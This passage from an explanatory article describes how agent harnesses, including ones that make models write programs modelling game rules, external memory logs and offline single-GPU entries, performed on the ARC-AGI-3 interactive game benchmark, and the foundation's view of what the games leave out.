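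So the early scores seriously understated what the models could infer about a game, but those models were also much worse at inferring this than Astra is. Running GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter would show how much of the rise in scores came from better models.

### Turning a game into a program

Some harnesses go further than preserving memory and have the model write the game's rules as a program. In general, the method works like this:

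1. Record every frame and action.
2. Write a program that predicts the next frame from the current frame and the chosen action.
3. Run the program on the recorded history and correct it wherever a prediction is wrong.
4. Use the program to search for a series of moves that should win the level.
5. Make those moves in the real game, and return to step 3 if anything unexpected happens.

This suits the scoring rule because the system can try thousands of moves inside its own program without using any actions. It also guards against the failures in the replays, because a theory that contradicts a recorded frame fails in step 3 even if the model assigns it high confidence. But a wrong theory can still pass if it fits everything recorded so far, as the click theory did in ka59.

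ARC Prize's community leaderboard describes several harnesses. Baseline1 checks a Python model of the game and plans with it, and reached 99.0% on the public games for $400. Retrodict requires every proposed rule to explain the recorded history before the agent uses more actions on it, and reached 99.9% for $654. Tycho, which can have a separate builder write the program, scored 100%. According to a developers' summary that westurner quotes on a forum, a similar harness called Schema reached 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's two settings alone, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 38.3% on the same games.

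The summary compares two responses to a failed prediction with an episode in physics. When experiments failed to detect the aether, the medium thought to carry light, Lorentz kept the aether and adjusted the rules, while Einstein dropped it from his description of the world. Similarly, the solver in a game may need to change what it treats as an object rather than add another exception to its rules.

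Writing a program does not guarantee success. DreamTeam's six agents also build a program that models the game, but it scored only 38.1% in May at a cost of $18,000. The harness also doesn't have to require a program. A research harness called PRO-LONG keeps the history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts. Strands Agents, which makes a software kit for AI agents and uses PRO-LONG's design, says the research found scores similar to Schema's with a sixth to a quarter of the tokens.

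When the ARC Prize Foundation ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the model wrote its own programs. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a path, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The foundation notes that the human testers had no such tools, so the results measure the model and tools together.

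Most of these harness scores are also self-reported and come from the 25 public games, whose solutions are available to anyone. A harness may work on only some games. In tests for the foundation, the Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at zero on another. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as a reason not to use specially built harnesses to measure general intelligence. The 97.1% score shows that Opus 4.6 could read the frames well enough to play, so poor perception can't explain why it scored zero on that game without the harness.

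### Playing offline

The contest tested harnesses on hidden games. Each entry had nine hours on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 graphics card and no internet connection, so the teams had to use open models small enough to run on that card.

The leading approaches changed within a year. Tufa Labs won a preview contest in 2025 with a score of 12.58%. Its network learned which actions would change the picture and explored as widely as it could, so that it might reach a win by chance. By June 2026, Tufa Labs was leading with The Duck, in which a language model with 27 billion parameters writes and runs Python as it plays. ARC Prize reports that the system can view the board as an image, as a raw grid or through a tool that picks out regions. The team found that handmade tools made the model play worse. The second- and third-placed entries used a language model that looked at images of the board and chose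 its moves directly.

Like the official software that OpenAI criticised, The Duck deletes its oldest messages. It still won the June prize, although no other leading entry had completely solved the memory problem either. Frieder designed a system that stores what it learns in files, which remain available after the earlier conversation is gone. The agent tests ideas with short series of actions and records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. The list of rejected ideas should help prevent the kind of drifting seen in GPT-5.5. The system learns about a new game only through these files and its current context, without changing the model's weights. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

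Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the final contest with 72.56% and Fields Model came second. The $700,000 Grand Prize for this track remains unclaimed. Alexis Fox, one of the developers of the Duke harness, and co-authors won the separate paper competition. Their method gives a model the complete record of its observations and actions, which it searches with code.

The winning score is higher than GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness in September, but the two systems played different hidden games under different conditions. Tufa Labs also built its system for this test, so the designers' knowledge of the format accounts for some of its score. Still, the result shows that a system running on a single graphics card can learn many unfamiliar games without help from a person or a company's servers.

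### What the games leave out

OpenAI presented Astra's 99.9% score as evidence of artificial general intelligence, according to Constantin. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees, and had said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove it. The foundation describes the test as tightly limited in scope and format. Its games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, so they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

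Experiments are much easier to interpret because the games are deterministic. An action that fails once will fail again whenever the game is in exactly the same state, whereas a single test of the unreliable machine in the blicket tasks could mislead. Each game also has a goal that its designer chose in advance, so the solver has to find the goal but doesn't have to decide what would be worth achieving.

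The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. In September, the foundation was also considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Such tasks may be harder to grade than games, because a program can detect that a player has won a level, but grading invention requires recognising good ideas that the test's designers didn't anticipate.
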